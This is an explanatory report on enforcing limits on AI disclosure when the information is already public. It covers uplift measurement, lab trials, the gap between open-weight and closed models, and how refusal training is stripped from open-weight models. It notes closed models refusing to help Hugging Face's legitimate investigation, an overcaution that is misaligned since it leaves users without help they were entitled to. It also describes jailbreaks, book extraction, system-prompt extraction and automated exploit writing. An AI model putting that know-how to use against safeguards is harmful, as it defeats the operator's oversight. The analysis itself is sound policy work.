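# Enforcing restrictions on what AI systems disclose when the information is already widely available

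## What a disclosure restriction is and where it can be imposed

A disclosure restriction is a rule that a deployed AI system must not give certain information to some or all of its users. Companies set these rules for their own products, and governments impose them on companies. Under such rules, chatbots decline to explain how to build a weapon, give out a stranger's address or recite a novel, and in some countries they will not discuss parts of the national history. The operator is whoever runs the system and can set its restrictions, which may be the developer that trained the model or a company that built a product on another firm's model.

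Much of the restricted information is already available on the open web, in libraries and from other AI models. The baseline is what a user could learn or do with those sources alone. Uplift is how much more the user can achieve with the system. Uplift can be zero, in which case a restriction may work perfectly without keeping anything from anyone.

In December 2021, CISA (2021), the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued a public alert about Log4Shell, a flaw in a component called Log4j that very many programs use to log what they do. The flaw let an attacker with no account on a machine take control of it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses Log4Shell as an example in a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a system to give an answer its safeguards should block. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would rank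 as serious, assuming no other tool could find the flaw at the time. The same jailbreak today scores zero, even though the model does the same thing, because the flaw is now public and every scanner detects it.

### One request and six places to stop it

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how Log4Shell works and how to write code that exploits it. For Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, Anthropic lists questions about historical vulnerabilities as benign and exploit development as "high-risk dual use", which it blocks. Information is dual use when it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, a security tester hired to break into a company's network needs an exploit as much as a thief does. An operator who wants to answer the first part of the user's question but not the second can act at six points.

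1. Training data. Before training, a developer can delete or redact text on the forbidden subject, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a staged filter of this sort for documents close to biological-weapons knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar scrub of sensitive personal data from everything the Beam model learned from.
2. Model parameters. These are the numbers that training sets and that hold whatever the model has learned, and a developer can try to erase a piece of knowledge from them afterwards ("unlearning") or steer it during training into a marked group of parameters for later removal. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls unlearning brittle, since further training can often bring the suppressed information back.
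3. Trained refusals. In refusal training a developer teaches the model to decline requests that it could answer. The knowledge stays in the parameters, so a jailbreak can still bring it out.
4. Classifiers. A classifier is a separate automated check that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges forbidden. The operator can set it to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band that Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the safety margin, and every legitimate request that it stops is a false refusal.
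5. Account checks. The operator can verify who is asking and give a known security team answers that it withholds from the public. It can also go the other way, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that the company has assessed as higher risk.
6. Review of logs. Later, the operator can search its records for patterns that no single exchange reveals, and restrict, suspend or ban the account. The answer has left the building by then, but the next one need not.

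Whether a model answers the exploit half of the question can depend heavily on who sends it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which the company began to release in September 2026, completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, its programme for verified defenders. The model was able to write the exploits in both cases, and the account's access level determined whether it did. An operator that can't distinguish between users in this way can only impose broad restrictions. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and it suspended Fable 5 for everyone.

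Few operators can reach all six points. A shop that builds a customer-service bot on someone else's model did not choose the training data and usually cannot touch the parameters. It can write instructions for the model, put a classifier of its own in front and ask customers to log in. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, separates the developer, the deployer, the end user and the person who later retrains or extends the model, because any of the four may be the one trying to defeat a safeguard. Of twenty mechanisms for governing models in use, Ansari rates fifteen as having commercial technology in production today. That readiness holds only against a deployer who cooperates and a user of low to medium capability. (The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.)

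The deployer's cooperation matters most with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Whoever runs a copy decides whether it has classifiers, account checks or logs, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Ansari notes that safeguards on an outside platform can persist after retraining removes the ones inside the model, but someone running the model at home doesn't use an outside platform.

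### Where the answer comes from

A chatbot can explain the Log4Shell vulnerability in three ways. It may have memorised the advisories in training, it may retrieve them from the web or from a document the user pastes in, or it may work out the flaw from Log4j's source code using general knowledge of programming. Restricting one of these routes leaves the other two open, so a chatbot may still be able to look up or work out a subject that its developer has removed from the training data.

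A model's parameters can hold long texts as well as isolated facts. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts in August and September 2025 to extract the text of eleven in-copyright books from four commercial systems. It measured the share of each book recovered, counting only long, near-verbatim passages. For the first Harry Potter novel, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% and Grok 3 produced 70.3% without a jailbreak, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% with one. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and all four models are now well behind the frontier, so these results don't reliably show how often a current system would do this. They do establish that a commercial system with safeguards could store nearly a whole novel in its parameters and reproduce it.

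Removing information from a model's memory doesn't stop the model from getting it from the prompt or a search tool. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers could still elicit basic French from a filtered model through material in the prompt. A chatbot trained on no text about Log4Shell can still find CISA's guidance page with one query if it has a search tool.

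Information that a model works out by reasoning is even harder to restrict at the source, because it may not appear in any document. OpenAI built a test from browser-engine flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended, so that the model could not have memorised them. While working on these, Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported, so there were no documents about them for a filter to remove.

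A model can also use one route when another fails. In another of OpenAI's tests, Astra received a description of a known flaw and its patch but failed to build a working exploit from them. It then recalled a different flaw from training and built a working exploit for that one.

The six points of control therefore differ in which sources of information they restrict. Filtering and unlearning act on memory, and affect reasoning only where it depends on what the model has lost. A list of forbidden websites acts on retrieval. A classifier applied to the finished answer checks the same text whether the model remembered, inferred or retrieved the information, which is probably a large part of why operators rely on classifiers so heavily despite their false refusals.

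### What operators restrict, and from whom

"Forbidden information" covers at least five kinds of information that have little in common. They differ in who is not supposed to learn the information and in whether merely delaying that person would achieve the restriction's purpose.

Hazardous information, such as instructions for a biological weapon or an exploit for unpatched software, gets the most attention. The people who should not have it are few and unidentified, and many more people have good reasons to ask for it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* notes that the abilities that help a researcher develop a treatment could also help someone develop a weapon. Slowing people down often achieves the aim of restricting this kind of information. OpenAI expects that a person trying to cause severe harm with biology would need repeated, tailored help across many steps, so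 it worries less about one bad answer and relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction". This reasoning is weaker when a single answer provides everything the person wants. Anthropic's draft scale allows graders to raise the severity of a jailbreak because of a single output, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software. Even then, delay helps because it gives the software's maintainers time to publish a fix.

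Disclosing personal information can cause harm even if only one person reads it. For example, the address of someone who has moved away from a violent former partner may well be in a public register, though most people who could look it up never will. Friction deters idle curiosity and makes bulk collection harder, but it offers little protection against the one person who badly wants the address. OpenAI and the makers of Beam act early by filtering their training data to reduce personal information, but a search tool can still find an address on a web page.

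Copyrighted text is an unusual case because anyone may buy or borrow the book, and the restriction only keeps the operator from making and distributing copies. To prevent lost sales, it should be enough to make extracting the book more trouble than buying it. That may not be enough to avoid legal liability. Ahmed and colleagues note that courts consider how easily a model's users can reproduce the text, which favours an operator with strong safeguards. But they also point to a German ruling, GEMA v. OpenAI, now under appeal, which found that the text memorised inside the model can itself be an infringing copy. If that view prevails, a classifier can't solve the problem, because the infringement exists before anyone asks a question.

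Political censorship differs from most disclosure restrictions in that it is aimed at the general public. A government that requires a chatbot to avoid the killings in Beijing in June 1989 wants most people in the country never to come across the subject, or to find it too tiresome to pursue. It can achieve this even if a historian can still read about the killings in a foreign newspaper archive, so making the information slower to find probably achieves most of what such a government wants.

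The last kind of restricted information is the operator's own confidential instructions, usually a system prompt, which is text an operator places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. A travel company might put its discount rules there. Neither users nor competitors are meant to read it, and making it harder to extract only delays disclosure, since the first person to extract the text can post it for everyone. This is also the only kind with almost no baseline availability at the start, because a search engine cannot find the discount rules until somebody leaks them. Operators disagree about whether the secret is worth keeping. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and does not try to prevent users from extracting them.

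### What "enforceable" can mean

People who argue about whether such restrictions are enforceable often have different guarantees in mind. The strictest is that nobody gets the answer. A rule that says "must not disclose", read literally, requires this, and the fugitive's address and the discount rules need something close to it. Developers do not claim to offer it. Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, similarly reports that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, including misuse that draws out weapons advice, proprietary business information or sensitive personal data.

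A more modest promise is that few people get the answer, and only with a lot of time, skill or money. The test case is a determined user, who keeps trying after a refusal and has time, skill or several accounts to use. The kind of jailbreak available matters a great deal to this user. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, so the next question needs a new one, while a universal jailbreak works on most forbidden questions in a domain. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model of the present type, and tries to make them hard to find. Operators estimate how hard by red-teaming, or making authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard. But this difficulty protects the information only if getting it elsewhere is harder still. Needing ten hours to get an explanation of Log4Shell out of a chatbot does not stop a user who can read CISA's page in five minutes.

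The remaining promise is that the operator will notice breaches and punish them. This can work against harms that take many steps, because a ban in the second week interrupts a project that needs three months. It cannot protect a secret that a single reply reveals. Punishment also tends to come late. When GAO investigators tested four chatbots in 2026, one company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended, according to *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (IBTimes UK, 2026). Users of a downloaded open-weight model have no account to suspend.

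## Measuring what a user could learn without the system

The baseline depends on the user and the task. A professional security tester with a search engine and a week would very likely get a Log4Shell exploit working. A teenager with an afternoon might not, although both can open the same web pages. Both could describe the flaw in minutes. So before measuring a baseline, an operator has to specify who the user is, how much time they have and what counts as success.

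The operator also has to decide which other sources users may consult in the comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of novices finish a task using a search engine, 24% finish it with a search engine plus an AI model that anyone can download, and 25% finish it with the operator's own unrestricted model. The operator's model adds 15 percentage points over search alone, but only one point over search plus the downloadable model. Since novices could use the downloadable model anyway, a perfect restriction on the operator's model would lower the completion rate by only one point. Most published trials compare people using AI with people using the internet without any AI tools. These trials measure what AI in general adds, which is usually more than any single company can withhold.

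Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, brought this kind of comparison into the debate over open-weight models. One side had pointed out that open models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, and the other had replied that the internet already did. Kapoor and colleagues proposed focusing on marginal risk, the extra risk a model creates beyond that of closed models or older technology such as web search. In their six-step procedure, the analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk without the model, describes the defences without it, gathers evidence of what the model adds, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

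Marginal risk is broader than uplift because it also accounts for defences. If a model helps a fraudster write better phishing emails and spam filters still catch them, the uplift is real but the marginal risk is small. Estimates of marginal risk also go out of date. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because attackers already had good tools for that, and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. The first judgement needs redoing now that GPT-6 Astra has found previously unreported browser flaws. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools, and the GAO's test of four chatbots did not compare them with search either.

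### Public facts and usable instructions

People who call information "already public" usually mean that each fact appears somewhere. Anyone who wants to act on the facts still has to find them, select the relevant ones, put them in order and correct mistakes, including their own. A chatbot might help with only some of these tasks.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI models and the internet with novices who had only the internet, over eight weeks in a laboratory. In one task, participants had to assemble pieces of DNA and work out for themselves which materials to request. Those with AI sent their first request sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates because the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents.

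Some of what a person needs is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or by watching someone else and seldom write down. In laboratory work, this includes keeping a sample sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes working out why a delicate experiment failed, and how to fix the next one, as a skill that nobody learns from a textbook alone. If the lack of such skills is the main obstacle, restricting text protects very little, because a person who had the text would still lack them.

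Tacit knowledge isn't always out of a novice's reach, though. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 55.3% of the novices with only the internet grew human cells through three rounds, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Video seems to teach some of the skill that written instructions leave out, so it belongs in the baseline.

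Experts are not a safe substitute for measuring. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before anyone knew them. The median virologist expected 30% of the internet-only novices to complete the three core tasks. The real figure was 6.6%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions but usually no laboratory training, had a median guess of 8%. (There were only 17 virologists, so their exact figure is shaky, though the order of the groups mostly held up when the researchers resampled the data. An operator who sets the baseline by asking a specialist "could someone do this from the internet?" should probably worry.)

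### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Let p0 be the share of people who succeed at the baseline and p1 the share who succeed with the system. Uplift can mean the difference, p1 − p0, or the ratio, p1 / p0. A rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 30% to 90% are both threefold, but if a thousand people try, the system produces 20 extra successes in the first case and 600 in the second. The difference is the better guide to how much harm a restriction could prevent, while the ratio makes it easier to compare tasks of unequal difficulty. Readers need the baseline to tell how many extra successes a claim like "five times more likely" represents.

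*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a primary term because it doesn't specify the study's design, the quantity the study estimates, or the direction of the effect. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks uses "capability gain" for much the same idea.

Ratios also mislead when the question is how much one set of answers taught somebody. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure this with multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. Their asker is itself an AI model, so they can read off the probability it gives to the correct option before and after it receives the system's answers. Going from 0.1 to 0.9 is a ninefold rise, and so is going from 0.001 to 0.009, though in the second case the asker still has almost no idea. They therefore multiply the logarithm of the ratio by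 the final probability:

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

With natural logarithms, the first case scores about 1.98 and the second about 0.02, roughly a hundred times less. The score is close to zero if the asker already knew the answer, whatever the system says, so the formula accounts for prior knowledge. However, it measures only belief in an answer, not whether anyone could carry out what the answer describes.

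### The trial of 153 novices

Researchers measure whether people can carry out a task by running a randomised controlled trial. They randomly assign participants to use the internet alone or the internet plus AI, so that any differences in talent and background between the groups are due to chance. Graders then score the results without knowing who had AI. The design also works outside biology. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026. In that trial, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges, half of them with AI tools.

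The early biology studies tested whether a chatbot helped people plan a biological attack, without any laboratory work. OpenAI and RAND each published one in January 2024. According to Kapoor and colleagues, neither found that a language model significantly increased access to the necessary information compared with the internet.

Hong and colleagues moved the test into a working laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet only. From June to August 2025, participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless materials in place of dangerous ones. The researchers gave participants goals but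 no protocols, and an inventory that included items the tasks did not require.

Firewalls blocked the internet group from using AI tools, including the AI summaries on search pages. The other group could use every leading model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. This makes the trial useful for judging restrictions, because it estimates how much those models helped such novices without classifiers, which is about the most that the classifiers could have withheld from them. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed the groups together before grading, and neither the graders nor the analysts knew which sample came from whom.

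The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The rate with AI was 1.4 percentage points lower, and the ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

The smaller measurements, however, favor the AI group, which had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that more people in the AI group completed each step except the last one of the DNA task. They then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that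 AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this post hoc analysis after low completion rates had weakened their planned tests.

### How both results can hold

The data are compatible both with AI making no difference and with AI helping by a factor of 1.4. Only nine people finished the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they got, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it would usually miss a modest effect. The interval around the main result runs from a quarter of the internet group's success rate to more than two and a half times it, which includes 1.42. The pooled estimate is more sensitive because it uses everyone who succeeded at any task, including the many who grew cells but never produced a virus. Its interval also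 includes 1, so it doesn't establish that AI helped. The trial does make a large effect, more than about 2.6 times per task, unlikely for these novices using these models.

Modest help at each step could matter more over a whole project. Suppose a project has five steps, a novice has a 60% chance of completing each one, and failing any step ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 7.8%. If a chatbot raises the chance at each step to 70%, a relative improvement of one sixth, the chance of finishing more than doubles to 16.8%. A trial that tested only one step with 75 people in each group would probably find no statistically significant effect.

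Now suppose that one of the five steps is very hard, with a 5% chance of success, and the chatbot doesn't help with it at all. Improving the other four from 60% to 70% raises the overall chance of success from about 0.65% to 1.2%. That chance still nearly doubles, but it rises by only about half a percentage point. DNA assembly was somewhat like this hard step in Hong and colleagues' trial, since it was one of the tasks that few people finished and the models were poor at it.

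The multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent, and in real projects they are not. Someone who is careful at one step tends to be careful at the next, and the people who reach step five are the ones who needed the least help. Hong and colleagues used their model to estimate the effect on the whole core sequence and got 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35), slightly less than for a typical single task. Compounding is therefore a reason not to dismiss small gains, but raising a per-task figure to the power of the number of tasks does not measure the effect on the whole sequence.

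### What is known about newer models

The models in that trial are more than a year old, and most are several generations behind. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models. Anthropic ran two uplift trials with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it tested in early 2026, one on virology protocols and the other on a catastrophic biology scenario. An unofficial summary of the model's system card, headed *Section 2*, puts the mean score in the protocol trial at 0.27 for the control group and 0.68, about 2.5 times as high, for people who used Mythos Preview in an agentic setup, where the model carries out chains of steps itself. People using Mythos Preview also made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6. If the summary is right, the gap between the two models suggests that uplift on paper is still growing, although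 someone would still have to carry out the protocols in a laboratory.

AISI's tests of earlier models came closer to real laboratory work. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, and AISI tested the capability in a real laboratory. AISI also reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have an AI model. This second finding is harder to use because some novices in Hong and colleagues' trial succeeded at hard tasks without AI, so a success rate with AI doesn't measure uplift unless there is a baseline to compare it with.

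The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expect slow change. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of an AI-assisted group would complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had expected 27% in 2025 and the result was 5.2%, so they may have over-corrected.

Trials of this sort will probably always lag behind new models. In an account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, one of the trial's researchers says it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were in the laboratory. He proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests that companies use at each release are still informative. This works only for models that run on the operator's own servers, because the operator cannot tighten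 safeguards on a downloaded model after a bad result.

### "It is all on the internet"

A good deal of evidence supports the view that these restrictions are pointless. The two studies from 2024 found no significant advantage over search, and neither did the laboratory trial in its main result, even with the classifiers off. There is similar evidence from medicine. *Study: AI chatbots may give unsafe medical advice*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes an Oxford trial in which nearly 1,300 people assessed medical scenarios and decided what to do, such as whether to go to hospital. Those with chatbots did no better than those who used online searches or their own judgement. The models did well on medical exams, but people often did not know what to tell them, and the models mixed good advice with bad. Kapoor and colleagues add that information may never have been the main barrier to a biological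 attack, in which case controls on later steps would protect people better than limits on what chatbots tell users.

People who worry about uplift reply that a chatbot does more than supply isolated facts. It assembles scattered material into a plan for one person's situation and then answers questions when the plan goes wrong, which no web page does. The strongest evidence comes from tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with AI and novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts using the internet, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported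 little difficulty in getting dual-use information.

That study has weaknesses. Ten people without a science background did most of the written and multiple-choice sets, and 47 with programming experience did the rest. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. A few participants found some of the questions posted online, and everyone knew which condition they were in. These problems don't seem enough to explain the whole fourfold effect, but they are reasons to distrust the exact figure and the comparison with experts.

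AI models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times. Novices also failed to get the most out of the models in the laboratory, where 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and heavier users did no better at cell culture than light ones. According to METR's account, trials may therefore underestimate how much the models could help people who had learned to use them or who had better tools built on top of them. Uplift could grow as users improve, even without new models.

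The two sides' results conflict less than their slogans do. AI helped a great deal when people had to produce a correct answer or plan on a screen, but only a little, or not measurably, when they had to make something work by hand. Writing an exploit for Log4Shell is entirely on-screen work, so the laboratory trial gives an operator little reassurance about software. The obstacles that stopped more than nine in ten novices have no obvious counterpart in software. The trial also tested only beginners attempting established procedures. Their result may not apply to experts, who can spot a wrong reagent in a model's answer and ask again. METR warns that testing whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons will be much harder.

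The evidence supports blocking sustained help more than it supports blocking facts. Users can look up a fact that is in an encyclopaedia, so refusing to state it withholds nothing from them. Any uplift the system provides comes from help such as spending three weeks diagnosing a user's failed experiments, and an operator can withhold that uplift by blocking such help, provided that no other model will give it.

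## Checking whether other AI models will answer

An operator's restriction applies only to its own system. If Fable 5 refuses to help someone write a Log4Shell exploit, that person can ask an older Anthropic model, another company's chatbot or an open-weight model on a rented server, and Anthropic won't see the request in the last two cases. The restriction keeps the exploit from that person only if every other model they can use also refuses or is unable to write it.

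Legitimate users also switch to other models when one refuses. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the servers of Hugging Face, which runs the largest public repository of AI models. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, advanced closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and refused to help, so Hugging Face used Chinese open-weight models instead. The refusals hindered the investigation without preventing Hugging Face from getting help elsewhere.

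An operator can test rival chatbots and the strongest open-weight models with the requests it intends to block, and have someone who knows the subject grade the answers, as in the replication of Fable 5's findings on weaker models. Counting refusals isn't enough, because a model that answers may answer wrongly. The check should also cover the operator's own older and smaller models, and copies of open-weight models whose safeguards someone has removed. The results go out of date whenever a stronger open-weight model comes out, which in 2026 has been every few months.

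### How far behind open-weight models are

Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the best models give a first guess before any testing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it calculated how long it had been since the best model of any kind scored no higher than that day's best open-weight model. The average was four months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

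"No better" is a lenient test. Epoch recalculated the scores many times on resampled data and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The overall score mixes many subjects, but an operator deciding about exploits needs a figure for cyberattacks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step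 attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months.

AISI puts this gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for the open-weight models it tested through most of 2025. The range slightly understates how far behind DeepSeek V4-Pro is, since on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier for cyberattacks even when it was released.

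It isn't clear that the gap is still closing. Two closed models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever measured, and AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the newer GLM-5.3 lagged closed models by six to seven months in cyber capability in October 2026. According to The Decoder, a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, outperformed GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at offensive cyber tasks. CAISI had earlier judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but was still "significantly less capable" than the strongest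 closed American models.

### From a lag to a length of time

If a developer restricts a new capability in a closed model from the day of release, the restriction withholds that capability until an open-weight model matches it and somebody removes that model's safeguards. Removing the safeguards adds little time, since copies of popular open-weight models without them appear online less than three days after release, according to CBS News' account of research by Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit. The restriction is therefore effective for about as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which is roughly four to seven months for cyberattacks.

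If the operator imposes the restriction some time after release, the delay comes off the total:

months withheld = lag − delay, or zero if the delay is longer than the lag

Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and GLM-5.2 matched it on AISI's short tasks in June. A restriction on tasks of that difficulty would have had some effect for about four months if it began in February, or about one month if it began in May. From July, it would have withheld very little from anyone who could run GLM-5.2.

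Multiplying the lag by the number of harms prevented each month gives a rough total. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 people a month attempt some attack, and that the unrestricted closed model would raise their chance of success by 4 percentage points over the baseline. The restriction then prevents two successes a month, or 8 over a four-month lag and 14 over seven months. Both totals are probably too high, because some of those people will wait for the open-weight model. Waiting won't help them if defenders have used the time to prepare. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. This time is more useful against some attacks than others, because four months is ample for patching a web server but very short for developing a vaccine.

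Each new model also reopens the window. A developer that restricts every new capability at release keeps the public some months behind the frontier for as long as downloadable models lag, even though each capability becomes available elsewhere after that delay. This is a reason to give restrictions a review date. By the end of 2026, downloadable models can do most of the tasks on a block list written early that year, and an operator that never prunes the list will keep refusing requests it should answer.

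Open-weight models don't lag behind closed ones on plain published facts, so an operator has no lag to exploit, however early it acts. For example, no closed model had a head start on how Log4Shell works, because CISA published its alert before any of today's models existed, and open-weight models were trained on the same public web as closed ones.

Exploits are less clear-cut. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but had not yet shipped them to users. For this kind of exploit, a closed model's refusal protects the public only from people who lack $1,000 or are unwilling to take the time to set up GLM-5.3. A closed model may still withhold much more by refusing to search for unreported flaws, which GPT-6 Astra can find.

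The lag doesn't matter for a travel company's discount rules or for copyrighted books. Rival models can't disclose the discount rules unless the rules have leaked, and with copyrighted books, the legal complaint is about the operator's own copy.

### What the estimates leave out

A four-month lag is an average over many tasks, but an operator restricts particular ones. Open-weight models may have no lag on some tasks and may be a year behind on others. AISI tested only cyberattacks and says its results support no conclusions about other capabilities, so an operator with a biology restriction can't use the cyber figure.

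Epoch gives two reasons to think its own figure is too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, so the real frontier may be further ahead than the one Epoch can score. The second reason matters less for a disclosure restriction, because an operator doesn't need to restrict a model's answers to the public if the public can't use the model.

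AISI's figure could be too high or too low. Its testers didn't try hard to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the figure probably understates what those models can do. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so a model that gets far in one might make no progress against a well-run company. When GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through the attack, AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan.

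Access also depends on hardware. The strongest open-weight models generally need a server, and those that fit on a home computer are weaker. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year. So a person with only a home computer may wait up to a year for a capability that someone with a rented server gets in four to seven months.

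Renting a model is inexpensive. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one full-length attack on its simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But anyone who rents out a ready-made copy of a model can, like other operators, keep logs, add a classifier and ban customers. To avoid these controls, users have to run the model themselves, and running a large model takes more money and skill than using a chatbot subscription.

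The skill needed to remove the safeguards has fallen quickly. In WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the head of an AI security company told NPR that this once took a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop could now do it. He sells protection against such models, so he has some interest in the claim, and a $400 laptop can run only a small model. Using the model well is a separate skill, which many of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial lacked even with access to the best closed models.

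### Why safeguards come off a downloaded model

After releasing a closed model, the developer can still watch for misuse, repair failed safeguards, decide who gets access and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. A developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy of an open model, which sends nothing back to the developer's servers.

Refusal training changes a model's parameters, so a copy of the model keeps it. But AISI describes this training as "often easily reversible" by anyone who has the parameters, since they can change them again to suppress the refusals and leave the knowledge in place. Filtering the training data works better here because it leaves less knowledge to recover.

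University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers at Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and found that the built-in safeguards of every one could be defeated. Tech Against Terrorism scores models from 0 to 100 on how consistently they refuse requests that a terrorist might make, with more weight on the more severe subjects. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 97 as Meta released it and about 3 after someone removed its safeguards.

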